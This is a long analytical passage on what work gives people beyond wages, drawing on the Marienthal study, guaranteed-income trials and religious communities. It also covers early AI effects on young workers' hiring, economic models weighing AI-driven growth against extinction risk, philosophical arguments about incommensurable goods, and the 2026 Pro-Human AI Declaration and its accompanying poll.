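Jahoda's theory grew out of research in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed in the Depression. The closure affected about three-quarters of the village's families, according to AGSO's *The Marienthal Study*. Researchers from Vienna arrived in late 1931. For about six months they handed out clothes, ran a clinic and took notes on everyone in the village.

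Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, in *Marienthal* (1933), called the unemployed men's free time "a tragic gift". Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 percent in two years, even though the library had stopped charging and had just acquired more books. Of 100 men, 88 no longer wore a watch. One man, asked to account for his day hour by hour, said of the late morning only that "in the meantime midday comes around". The researchers classed 70 percent of families as resigned, meaning they kept the house in order but had stopped making plans, 23 percent as unbroken, and 7 percent as having collapsed.

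The women were "merely unpaid, not really unemployed", because cooking and mending filled their days. When the mill was running, they had done the housework late at night after a full shift, yet many wanted to go back to the mill. One said she didn't want to return only for the money, and that nobody was really alive alone between her own four walls.

Poverty could explain much of this. The families lived on about a quarter of normal wages, and one boy missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. A woman who was reading less said that people had other problems. Some of the most energetic people had also left before the researchers came. So the study shows what happens when people lose both work and money, an outcome optimists want to avoid.

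### What unemployment costs besides wages

Economists have tried to separate the two losses by following the same people as they gain and lose jobs. Suppose satisfaction with life depends on the logarithm of income, with strength *b*, and falls by a further amount *c* when someone is unemployed. If a man's income drops from *y*₀ to *y*₁ when he loses his job, the share of his unhappiness that has nothing to do with money is

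*c* / (*c* + *b* ln(*y*₀/*y*₁))

Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, studied working-age men in Germany and found that lost income accounted for much less of unemployment's effect on life satisfaction than other factors did. In an earlier paper, *Unemployment*, they put the share not due to lost income at 85 to 93 percent. Helliwell and Huang (2011), in *New measures of the costs of unemployment*, found that the non-income effect was several times the income effect in the United States too. These figures may be too high, because people's satisfaction probably depends on the income they can count on for years, and a survey that asks about one year's income will tend to underestimate how much income matters.

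Unhappy people may also be more likely to lose their jobs. To account for this, some researchers have studied only workers whose company closed. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* reports that these workers became less satisfied too.

However, Winkelmann and Winkelmann found no similar effect among people outside the labour force. This suggests that lacking a job hurts mainly when people want one or think they ought to have one. According to IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness*, unemployment does more harm where people are more strongly expected to work, such as places with strong Protestant values. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they officially retired and were no longer expected to work, even though they had not been working before.

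This supports the optimists' view, because the shame might fade if nobody had a job, though perhaps slowly. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* describes a group of East Germans, half of whom had experienced unemployment by the age of 23, after their country's economy collapsed. Although unemployment was common among them, those who had experienced it were still less satisfied with their lives 20 years later. Some of them may have been less satisfied to begin with.

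Measures of satisfaction also miss part of what the popes care about, which is whether people grow as human beings. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared older people in the United States, England and 11 other European countries, and concluded that early retirement weakens memory. A retired man can be content while his abilities decline, and Leo would say that he has gained free time but hasn't grown as a person.

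### A job or the same money

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment comparing work with cash among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who cannot legally take formal jobs there. Some were paid to work part-time, walking around their part of the camp and tallying their neighbours' activities. Others got the same money without the work, and the rest got only a small fee for answering surveys. The job raised well-being by 0.21 on a standardised index. The cash raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to give up a payment to keep working unpaid.

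The workers felt more valuable to their families, but the researchers found little sign that being with other people or the purpose of the work had helped. Jahoda may therefore have been right that work gives people standing but wrong about some of its other benefits. Only 11 percent of the refugees had worked in the previous month, so they had little reason to be ashamed of being idle. But having a job is a distinction when so few people have one, so the benefit might have been smaller if everyone had got one.

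The best-known American cash trial gave people money without asking them to do anything in return. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, the project was driven by Sam Altman's belief that AI may make a basic income necessary, and OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million that participants received.

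The larger payment reduced participation in the labour market by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one or two hours a week, which falls short of the abandonment of work that some conservatives fear. People spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers could rule out even small changes in the time they spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Well-being rose in the first year, then fell back to the level of the comparison group.

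Other American trials have had mixed results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) covers 30 randomised trials that reported effects on employment. On average, the share of people with jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest trials it fell by 3.2 points. The large trials deserve more weight, because many of the others were very small and lost track of a large share of their participants.

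Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But Swedish winners cut back on work only modestly, so this is mostly evidence that people like having both money and a job they could leave.

### A society nobody has observed

None of these groups lived in a rich society that no longer needed anyone's labour.

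| Group | Secure income? | Chose not to work? | Did most people around them have jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people in Marienthal | No | No | No |
| Refugees in Bangladesh | No | No | No |
| Unemployed Germans | In part | No | Yes |
| Retired people | Mostly | Often | Yes |
| Lottery winners who stopped working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People in a rich country where AI does the work | Perhaps | No | No |

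The German studies probably make a future without jobs look worse than it would be, because unemployed Germans felt the stigma of failing to find work while their neighbours had jobs. Studies of pensioners and lottery winners probably make it look better than it would be, because many of these people chose when to stop working, and pensioners, unlike a 20-year-old who will never have a job, can look back on a career.

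How many people stop working also matters. A retired man's favourite café stays open because other people work there and eat there on their lunch breaks. When nearly everyone in Marienthal stopped working, the theatre club lost some of its best actors and the park became overgrown, though plenty of people had time to weed it. A richer village could have paid a gardener or had a robot do it, but nobody knows whether its people would have kept putting on plays.

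### Scholars, monks and gentlemen

Some groups have lived well with little paid work for generations. Nearly half of ultra-Orthodox Jewish men in Israel have no job, many of them because they study the Talmud full time. In government surveys, the ultra-Orthodox say they are more satisfied with their lives than other Israeli Jews do, although they are much poorer. A married man who studies at an academy has everything on Jahoda's list except a proper wage. He has fixed hours, a study partner who expects him, a reputation that may help his children marry well, and a belief that his study helps to sustain the world.

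Theravada Buddhist monks are forbidden to dig the soil or handle money, and the villagers who feed them believe that giving this food brings them merit. Benedictine monks do work, because their rule calls idleness the enemy of the soul, but they don't work for wages.

Someone else has to support these men. About four in five ultra-Orthodox women have jobs, and the state subsidizes the academies. Many other Israelis resent the subsidy. AI could remove that source of resentment by doing the work that now supports the scholars. It would not help a boy who grows up in the community and hates the Talmud. Monks, unlike him, choose their life and spend years as novices before they commit to it.

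The leisured rich are a less encouraging example. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that machines would free most people from the need to work, but he looked at how the wealthy of his day were living and called the outlook "very depressing". Charles Darwin, who never needed a salary, did use his freedom very well. But an English gentleman owed some of his standing to nearly everyone else having to work, so a whole society could not share that standing.

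These groups show that people can do without a job, but they don't show that free time is enough. The scholars and monks have very little free time, because other people expect them somewhere early in the morning. They have a shared purpose instead of a job, and a government can't simply give people such a purpose. People without work may also find a bad purpose. Forty years after the Marienthal study, Lazarsfeld thought it quite probable that Hitler's movement owed part of its early success to taking unemployed men into barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary training.

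Capable machines are less likely to undermine religious purposes than many others. A volunteer who translates leaflets for a charity may see little point in continuing if AI does it better. A monk believes that God wants prayers from him in particular, so a machine cannot take his place. Family life offers something similar to people without faith, since a small girl who wants her father at bedtime wants him even if a machine could tell better stories.

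### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI has not yet caused large-scale job losses across the American economy as a whole, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which examined payroll records up to June 2026. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

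Economists dispute whether AI is the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the case for blaming AI is flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. They also admit that it shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in their data than in national surveys. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

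If AI is responsible for the American gap, the harm is different from Marienthal's, because graduates whom nobody hires never get the place in the world that the mill workers lost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment had grown among experienced workers whose jobs depend on tacit knowledge. People acquire this knowledge through practice and mentoring, which young people can hardly get if nobody hires them.

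### Five remedies

Many populists would protect existing jobs. Joel Thayer wants AI to assist workers without replacing them, and argues in *AI must serve human flourishing* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a society which puts productivity before job security and family stability is "deeply broken". But he would hand dangerous or dehumanising tasks over to machines, and he counts coding among them. Many programmers would disagree, so if a law protected only worthwhile jobs, someone would have to decide which jobs are worthwhile.

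New Jersey protects petrol station attendants' jobs by forbidding drivers to pump their own petrol. The attendants get wages, regular hours and some company, but they may find it hard to feel needed when they know that drivers in other states manage without them. A government could instead share out the work that people still do better than machines. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*, which uses a large German survey, suggests that people who work fewer hours lose little of what Jahoda thought a job provides. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found that people in Britain who did even eight hours of paid work a week had much better mental health than unemployed people. A one-day week might therefore preserve much of what people get from a job, if employers could organise it.

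Wage subsidies would make people cheaper to hire. In a version proposed by the American conservative Oren Cass, the government pays half the difference between a worker's market wage and a target wage. With a target of $15 an hour, someone whose employer pays $9 would take home $12. If competition from AI pushed the market wage down to $1, she would take home $8, and taxpayers would provide $7 of it. Subsidies like this work well while employers still want workers at a fairly low wage, but the government ends up providing most of the worker's pay if employers hardly want them at all.

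Austria has tried doing so openly, in Marienthal itself. From 2020 to 2024 the public employment service offered a job to everyone in the municipality who had been out of work for about a year. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, report that nobody refused a job after the preparatory training, though they could have stayed on benefits. Participants gained in all the respects Jahoda had listed, as well as in income, and the gains largely lasted. The researchers found no sign that other residents lost their jobs because of the programme. The programme temporarily raised the employment service's spending by 28 percent, and participants' incomes rose by as much as it cost. But the first group had only 62 people, and most of their neighbours had ordinary jobs. Finding useful tasks for a whole country would be much harder, especially if machines could do most of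 them.

A basic income replaces only the wages people earn from work. Shared ownership also provides only money, but it may do more for people's standing because a dividend belongs to them by right. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians who want to cut it have to justify the cut to people who regard the money as theirs. The dividend was $1,606 in 2019, far too little to live on. Either policy would make it easier for people to do unpaid work they think is worthwhile, but they would have to find that work themselves.

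Support for family and care work comes closest to what many religious conservatives want. Finland already pays an allowance to parents who look after a child under three without using public day care. Care work has a timetable and is plainly useful, and it gave structure to the days of Marienthal's women. The village's men could have done it too, but mostly didn't. On a typical morning, about 12 in 100 men were doing major household jobs and 6 were looking after children. Money and free time will not lead men to take up care work if they and their neighbours still think of it as women's work.

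Care can also be lonely. Marienthal's women missed the mill even though their neighbours were at home all day too, so carers would need a place to meet as well as an allowance. The village once had one, a nursery school that the workers built for their children, but it closed because they could no longer pay the teacher.

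## Can human losses be weighed against economic growth?

A government that pays people to look after children, or requires firms to keep training junior staff, gives up some economic output. To decide how much to give up, it has to compare that output with what it is protecting. Economists have attempted a similar comparison for a more drastic loss, human extinction.

### Growth against survival

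In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate *g* but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. The society chooses *T*, the number of years, and any survivors then keep the standard of living they have reached. In the simplest case, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Expected well-being is then

exp(−δ*T*) · (*u* + *gT*)

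where the first factor is the chance that humanity survives, *u* is how good life is today, and *gT* is the gain from growth. Another year adds *g*, but it puts at risk everything people would have by then. They should stop when *g* = δ(*u* + *gT*), which gives

*T* = 1/δ − *u*/*g*

Jones sets *g* at 10 percent, δ at 1 percent and *u* at 6. He uses 6 because the figures American policymakers usually use imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. The society should therefore run the AI for 100 − 60 = 40 years. Consumption would rise about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction would be about one in three. Jones admits that he made up the figure for the risk, and the result depends heavily on it. At 2 percent a year the formula gives a negative number, so the society should never switch the AI on.

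The result also depends on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off, which economists describe with a number called risk aversion. In the simplest case, this number is 1. If it is 2, well-being follows the curve 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is 6 now and can never quite reach 7, so even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better. The society would then run the AI for four and a half years, consume 57 percent more, and accept a 4 percent chance of extinction. With higher risk aversion, the society therefore accepts a much smaller risk of extinction, but still accepts some. Jones (2025) argues in a set of slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that people who already live well mainly need more years to enjoy it. Growiec and Prettner are more cautious, and find that a planner with realistic risk aversion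 would often prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

Medical progress makes a large gamble look reasonable again. In a second version of the model, people face the risk of extinction only once. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones finds that they should accept a risk of about 5 percent for 10 percent growth, but 29 percent if the AI also halves the death rate. They accept more risk because they stand to gain years of life, which lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He considers only people who are already alive, not those whom extinction would prevent from being born.

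Poorer people have more to gain from the same growth. In the simplest case, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American has a *u* of about 3.7. At a risk of 2 percent a year, she should want the AI to run for 13 years, while the average American should refuse to start it. A catastrophe would kill both the mother in Lagos and a lawyer in Boston, but they could disagree about running the AI even if they shared all their values.

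### Adding a human loss to the sum

Jones's model measures consumption and survival, but not people's character. If everyone became 55 times richer but no longer knew how to apologise or keep a friend, the outcome would count as a complete success in his model. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) similarly criticises models that count only consumption, utility or survival, because they leave much of what makes a life good unspecified.

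A critic could try to add the missing item. The following extension is only an illustration and is not part of Jones's model. Suppose that every year of AI-driven growth also damages people's character and relationships, and that this lowers their well-being as much as losing *k* points of growth would. The formula becomes

*T* = 1/δ − *u*/(*g* − *k*)

| Yearly human loss (*k*) | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
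|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 points of growth | 25 | 12 times | 22 percent |
| 3 points | 14 | 4 times | 13 percent |
| 4 points | 0 | unchanged | none |

The number of years falls quickly because the risk of extinction already offsets six of the ten points of growth at the start, leaving only four for a human loss to offset. If the AI could not kill anyone, the society should stop only when the human loss was as large as the growth itself. The calculation therefore supports people who worry about character mainly if they also worry about extinction.

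Nobody knows the value of *k*. The experiments on lost skill measured things like exam marks and the number of polyps found, and there is no agreed way to convert those into percentage points of economic growth.

The calculation can also give a perverse answer. Suppose the damage happened all at once when the society switched the AI on, lowering well-being from 6 to 5. By this calculation, switching it on would still be barely worthwhile, and the society should then run it for 50 years instead of 40, because the survivors' lives would be worth less and their deaths would be a smaller loss. Anyone who believes that a person's worth doesn't depend on how well her life is going has good reason to distrust this reasoning.

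### Goods without a common scale

Philosophers call two goods incommensurable if no common scale measures both. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to become a nun or a surgeon, and the hospital offers her an extra $1,000 a year. She is probably still undecided, though the money would have settled the matter if the two lives had been exactly equal in value. The philosopher Joseph Raz used cases like this to argue that two options can be neither equal nor ranked. He also thought that refusing to put a price on some goods is part of having them, so a husband who would name a fee for leaving his wife for a month has misunderstood marriage.

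If Raz is right, no value of *k* is correct, because character and consumption don't share a unit. People can still choose between them, as the woman eventually will, but not by calculation. Two countries could disagree about whether to accept some loss of skill in return for new cures without either being mistaken.

Immanuel Kant wrote that anything with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, while a person has dignity, which is above all price. Laws already treat dignity as a limit. For example, a man may not sell himself into slavery, however much the buyer offers and however much the money would help his children.

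Such a limit works well when an act clearly crosses it. It is harder to apply to the gradual losses that many conservatives fear. A husband who has an AI model write his apologies could lose his honesty over ten years, even though no single apology violated anyone's dignity and there was no point at which the law or his wife should have stopped him.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, defends a conservative "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something better could replace it. He thought people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its connection with them. He also thought they should accept some things as given, as Sandel says parents should accept their children.

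*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013) gives a hypothetical case in which Michelangelo has carved his David from a unique material. He later realises that he could destroy the David and reuse the material for an even more beautiful statue of Eve. Someone who cared only about the total amount of beauty would tell him to do so, but Cohen would tell him to keep the David.

Cohen applied the same thought to human nature. He wouldn't want genetic engineers to remove all of people's bad traits, such as envy, partly because those traits help make human beings "the particular valuable creatures that we personally cherish". Buchanan wants to judge each trait separately, but someone who loves an old friend doesn't decide which of his faults to keep. The paper on enhancement replies that Cohen's view doesn't rule out all enhancement, and may even favour enhancements that preserve what people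 value. Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, argues that people may need to enhance themselves to keep their present values. For example, if only people with better memories could still do skilled work alongside machines, a woman who valued being needed would have a conservative reason to improve her memory.

Cohen allowed a large enough improvement to outweigh the bias, though he thought people should still regret what they lost. Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays, points out that this makes the bias one more quantity to weigh. People should replace *x* with *y* when

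*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

where Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* has because it exists. An economist can put that into a sum. Bader thinks it would make more sense to say that existing things have a status people must respect, which is closer to Kant's view of persons.

Bader also notes that *y* gains the same extra weight as soon as it exists. A generation that grew up with AI companions would have Cohen's reason to cherish that way of life and resist giving it up. Conservatives who accept Cohen's argument therefore need to act before the change, because afterwards the argument will support keeping the new way of life.

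Other philosophers explain the bias in ways that make the loss easier to count. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, says that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a kind of value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the pain people feel when they lose things they are attached to. On Quigley's account, the bookkeeper has a reason to want her profession to survive, but her granddaughter, who never worked in it, may not.

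### Every policy sets a price

Economists reply that governments weigh these goods all the time. A state that raises its speed limit accepts some extra deaths in return for quicker journeys. During the Covid pandemic, many governments weighed worship and companionship against survival when they closed churches and kept families away from dying relatives. A government that refuses to calculate still makes these trade-offs, but voters find it harder to see what they gave up.

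In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a roughly 0.3 percent mortality risk from Covid. U.S. policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which makes it worth $100,000 per person to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. From this, Jones concludes that in most of his scenarios the country could justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if it gave no weight to future generations.

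The economists are right that governments can't avoid choosing, but that doesn't mean all their choices reflect one scale. The response to Covid cost around $3,000 per person, when output per person was about $75,000. If it had removed the whole risk, it would have cost $1 million for every life saved, a tenth of the official figure. Part of the gap may reflect the age of most victims, who had fewer years left to lose. An economist might still conclude that officials should be more consistent, but Raz could say that there was no correct price for them to apply.

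A government can also set limits without converting every gain and loss into one unit. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies rules for slowing AI development and reports the risk of catastrophe separately from the value of AI services. In a scenario based on figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of it. One policy that puts safety research first would lower this to 8 percent, even if the research were somewhat less productive than expected, but customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. A legislator could weigh the two figures and decide whether the added safety justified the loss. She could do the same with a report that listed economic growth beside the share of young lawyers who can still draft a letter.

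But limits can conflict. Gan considers a government that promises both to cap the monthly danger and to prevent delays long enough for a rival to catch up. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. Otherwise, it has to decide which promise matters more and break the other.

### Measures beside GDP

A government that wants to notice human losses needs to measure more than output, and Pope Leo calls for measures of progress alongside GDP (paragraph 159). Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have proposed one called GDP-B, which adds the benefit people get from new and free goods. They estimate that benefit by asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up a service. The $55 that students wanted for leaving TikTok on their own would therefore raise GDP-B, although many of them would have paid to get everyone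 off it.

Ruan adds that such answers are less reliable once AI systems influence what people want. She would instead judge an economy by whether it helps people flourish, using a profile that covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Each country's profile would show if it had become richer but lonelier. There would also be minimum levels, and gains elsewhere could not make up for falling below them, so better entertainment could not compensate for the collapse of a community's health. But somebody has to define spiritual well-being, and Ruan's theory also values a "collective expansion of consciousness", which many Baptists would not recognise as progress. She wants the people affected to help choose the measures, which makes the choice fairer, though they could still disagree.

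Happiness could offer a more neutral measure, but studies disagree about how it relates to income. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. They are still no happier on average than in the early 1970s. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers later found that the logarithmic link between countries' incomes and satisfaction, which optimists cite, does not weaken in rich countries. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' daily mood stopped improving above about $75,000 a year. In 2023 Kahneman re-examined the question with Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers, and they found that happiness kept rising with income for most people and levelled off, at around $100,000, only among the unhappiest.

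If well-being keeps rising with the logarithm of income, Jones's simplest case is about right and a society should risk a great deal for growth, but if well-being levels off, the society should risk very little. Across countries, each doubling of income goes with roughly half a point more satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and Americans average a little under 7. A 55-fold rise in income is nearly six doublings, which would take them almost to the top of the scale if the pattern held. The surveys can't settle whether it would, because nobody has ever surveyed a country that rich. A happy country might also fail Leo's test, because people can be satisfied without having grown in judgment or love.

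### Whether growth improves people

Growth might also do some moral good. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that societies become more tolerant, fair and democratic when most people's living standards are rising. In his account, people judge how they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with their neighbours. A man who earns more than he did ten years ago cares less if an immigrant next door is catching up with him. If his income has stopped rising, he can feel he is doing well only by comparison with his neighbours, so he defends his standing among them.

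Friedman's evidence comes mostly from history. Southern states passed many of their segregation laws during and after the hard times of the late nineteenth century, and Congress passed the major civil rights laws during the boom of the 1960s. He acknowledged that the Great Depression is an exception, because Americans responded by building a fairer welfare state. With so few episodes, other causes are hard to rule out.

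If he is right, a country that gives up growth to protect its people's character may damage their character in another way. In the illustration above, *k* would be negative if the moral gains from growth exceeded the losses. If *k* were minus one point, the society should run the AI for about 45 years instead of 40. But Friedman was writing about growth that reaches most people. If AI made its owners rich while the bookkeeper's income stood still, his theory would predict more resentment. The theory also doesn't imply that 30 percent growth makes people kinder than 3 percent does, since people would be doing better than before in either case.

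### Enough instead of more

Some secular critics would rather stop treating growth as a goal in rich countries. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* takes this post-growth position. Like Leo, it questions whether GDP measures progress, but its reasons are that economic activity uses up energy and materials, that growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway, and that extra income adds little to well-being once people have met their needs. The surveys of income and happiness count against the strongest version of that last claim, though Easterlin's finding gives it some support.

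They also fear for people's sense of purpose. They compared 417 occupations and found that, in 2013, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be those workers found least satisfying. In estimates from 2023, the pattern had weakened or even reversed, because language models can do parts of the work of teachers and therapists. They want AI to take over dangerous and monotonous tasks. They would use the proceeds to guarantee people useful jobs, because they think a basic income could leave a "meaning vacuum".

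They also call for "collective self-limitation", in which communities decide together how much is enough. Oakeshott preferred the sufficient to the superabundant, so he would have liked this idea, but he would hardly have supported the sweeping programme that comes with it, which includes caps on resource use and collective ownership of the leading AI laboratories.

They would have governments meet several minimum standards at once without exceeding the planet's limits, rather than maximise one total. The economist Kate Raworth pictures this approach as a doughnut. Under this approach, no amount of one good can make up for a shortage of another. This avoids putting a price on friendship or health, but it doesn't settle what to do when a government can't meet every standard. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, AI improves health and education but worsens employment and social cohesion,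 and a government would still have to decide which shortage to deal with first.

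## How people who disagree could decide together

When a government cannot meet every standard at once, its citizens will disagree about which one to give up, because they disagree about what a good life is. Suppose a company offers a town's schools an AI tutor for every pupil from the age of six. A nurse who works nights is delighted, because she is asleep when her son gets stuck on fractions. A Baptist couple object, because they want their daughter to learn patience from people, including people who are sometimes impatient. The school board would override the couple if it made the tutor compulsory, but if it banned the tutor, it would deny the nurse's son help for the sake of an idea of childhood that his mother doesn't share.

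If the board leaves the choice to each family and most choose the tutor, the school may close its homework club for lack of pupils, and teachers may start setting work that assumes everyone has a tutor at home. The couple could still refuse the tutor, but they could no longer have the kind of school they wanted. Leaving a technology to the market therefore tends to favour people who don't mind what it changes.

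### Agreeing for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that free countries would always have disagreements like this one. He argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) that free people's views about the meaning and purpose of life will stay diverse and may become more so, and that only an oppressive state could unite them around a single view. He later called this "reasonable pluralism", a term that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* applies to both religious and philosophical worldviews. The disagreement is reasonable because the deepest questions are hard, and conscientious people with different upbringings and experiences will answer them differently, so the nurse and the couple need not think each other foolish or wicked.

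Rawls hoped such people could still support the same basic rules, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the example of religious freedom. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to it, because of a human dignity known through both revelation and reason. An atheist can defend the same right without believing in revelation.

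Rawls contrasted this with a truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only where neither side could win. Rawls's test is whether each group would still support the rule if that group became the strongest.

He also gave basic liberties priority over making a country richer and over promoting any particular idea of human flourishing. On this view, a government that wanted to raise output could not order the couple's church to use AI, and a government that wanted to improve the nurse's soul could not stop her from reading about Buddhism.

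Most decisions about AI, including the one about tutors, do not involve such basic liberties. Rawls wanted citizens to justify their votes on the most fundamental questions with reasons that people of other faiths could accept, but he applied this standard only weakly to ordinary laws. Both sides in the town could meet it anyway, because he counted an efficient economy and stable families among the values that everyone may appeal to. The couple could also cite the trial in Turkey, where pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in an exam taken without it. They could quote the Book of Proverbs too, as long as they also had a reason that people of other faiths could accept.

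### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute tried to find shared rules for AI at a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), about 90 people came, and none knew who else would be there until they entered the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials and organisers from the left of the Democratic Party. Brian Boyd, who wrote most of the AI ethics council's founding document, attended as the institute's liaison to religious groups. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because its staff had seen companies dominate other meetings. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed its earlier, more optimistic set of principles in 2017.

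The Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. It contains 33 principles in five groups. The participants ratified the text after it had gone through several workshops, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026).

| Group | Number of principles | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly |
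| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | Governments should not bail out AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | AI should not supplant family, friends or faith communities |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | AI systems must not become legal persons |
| Responsibility of AI companies | 7 | Executives should face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm |

Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports 34 principles, probably because a draft that the Future of Life Institute prepared for the meeting lists one of them twice.

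Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, both signed, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. The organisations that signed included the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The Tech Institute is separate from the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, which did not sign. The list of participants included staff of the Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, but neither organisation is among the endorsers.

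The signatories seem to have had different reasons, as Rawls would have expected. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, whom Hardin quotes, supported the principles because he thinks the technology industry and Washington are trying to replace people and their families, an effort he calls "transhumanist". Unions care more about bargaining power. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AFL-CIO asks for good union jobs and for workers to have a say while companies are still developing the technology. A Baptist and a union organiser could both oppose replacing teachers with software, the organiser out of concern for wages and the Baptist for other reasons.

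It is less clear that the agreement would survive a change in power. Under one principle, major decisions about AI's role in work and society need democratic support, and no company or government may make them alone. Signatories on the left would have to insist on this even if a president they liked wanted to ban AI from offices by decree. Bannon has already passed a similar test, when he fought his own party's attempt to block state AI laws while the party controlled the White House and Congress.

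At least 94 percent of participants supported each principle. But the institute chose whom to invite, and it kept out the people most likely to object. The signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles, and the preamble, which describes a race to replace people, is attributed only to the institute. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, wrote that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

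### What the poll shows

The institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters in February. According to Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 80 percent preferred an approach that keeps people in charge, protects children and holds companies accountable, while 10 percent preferred fast progress with few rules. The first approach had the support of 89 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 73 percent of Trump's.

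The stated margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, about what a simple random sample of 435 people would give, so the weighting reduced the poll's effective sample size by more than half. That hardly matters with a lead of 70 points, but the wording does matter. The first statement offered protection for children, privacy and relationships without mentioning any trade-off, such as a later cure or a smaller pay rise. The poll therefore shows that voters in both parties like these aims, but not what they would give up for them.

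One pair of statements bears directly on the school. Seventy-three percent chose the statement that AI should not replace meaningful relationships and that children deserve extra protection. Fifteen percent chose the alternative, which was to let AI serve as tutors, coaches or companions if users want. Neither statement fits the nurse, who wants an AI tutor for her son but not an artificial friend. Because the second statement grouped tutors with companions, a school board would be wrong to read the result as a vote against AI tutors.

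### What shared rules leave open

The declaration would still be useful to the board because it contains principles that the nurse and the couple could both vote for. Under these principles, the tutor would have to tell pupils that it is a machine, and the company could not design it to make them emotionally attached. The company would also have to test it for harm to pupils' mental health before pupils used it, and accept legal liability for defects.

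They would then disagree about how to apply the principle that AI companies must not deprive children of "essential experiences for healthy development". The couple think these experiences include struggling with fractions beside a tired teacher, while the nurse thinks the essential experience is finally understanding them. The declaration does not define the term, and it would probably have lost signatories if it had.

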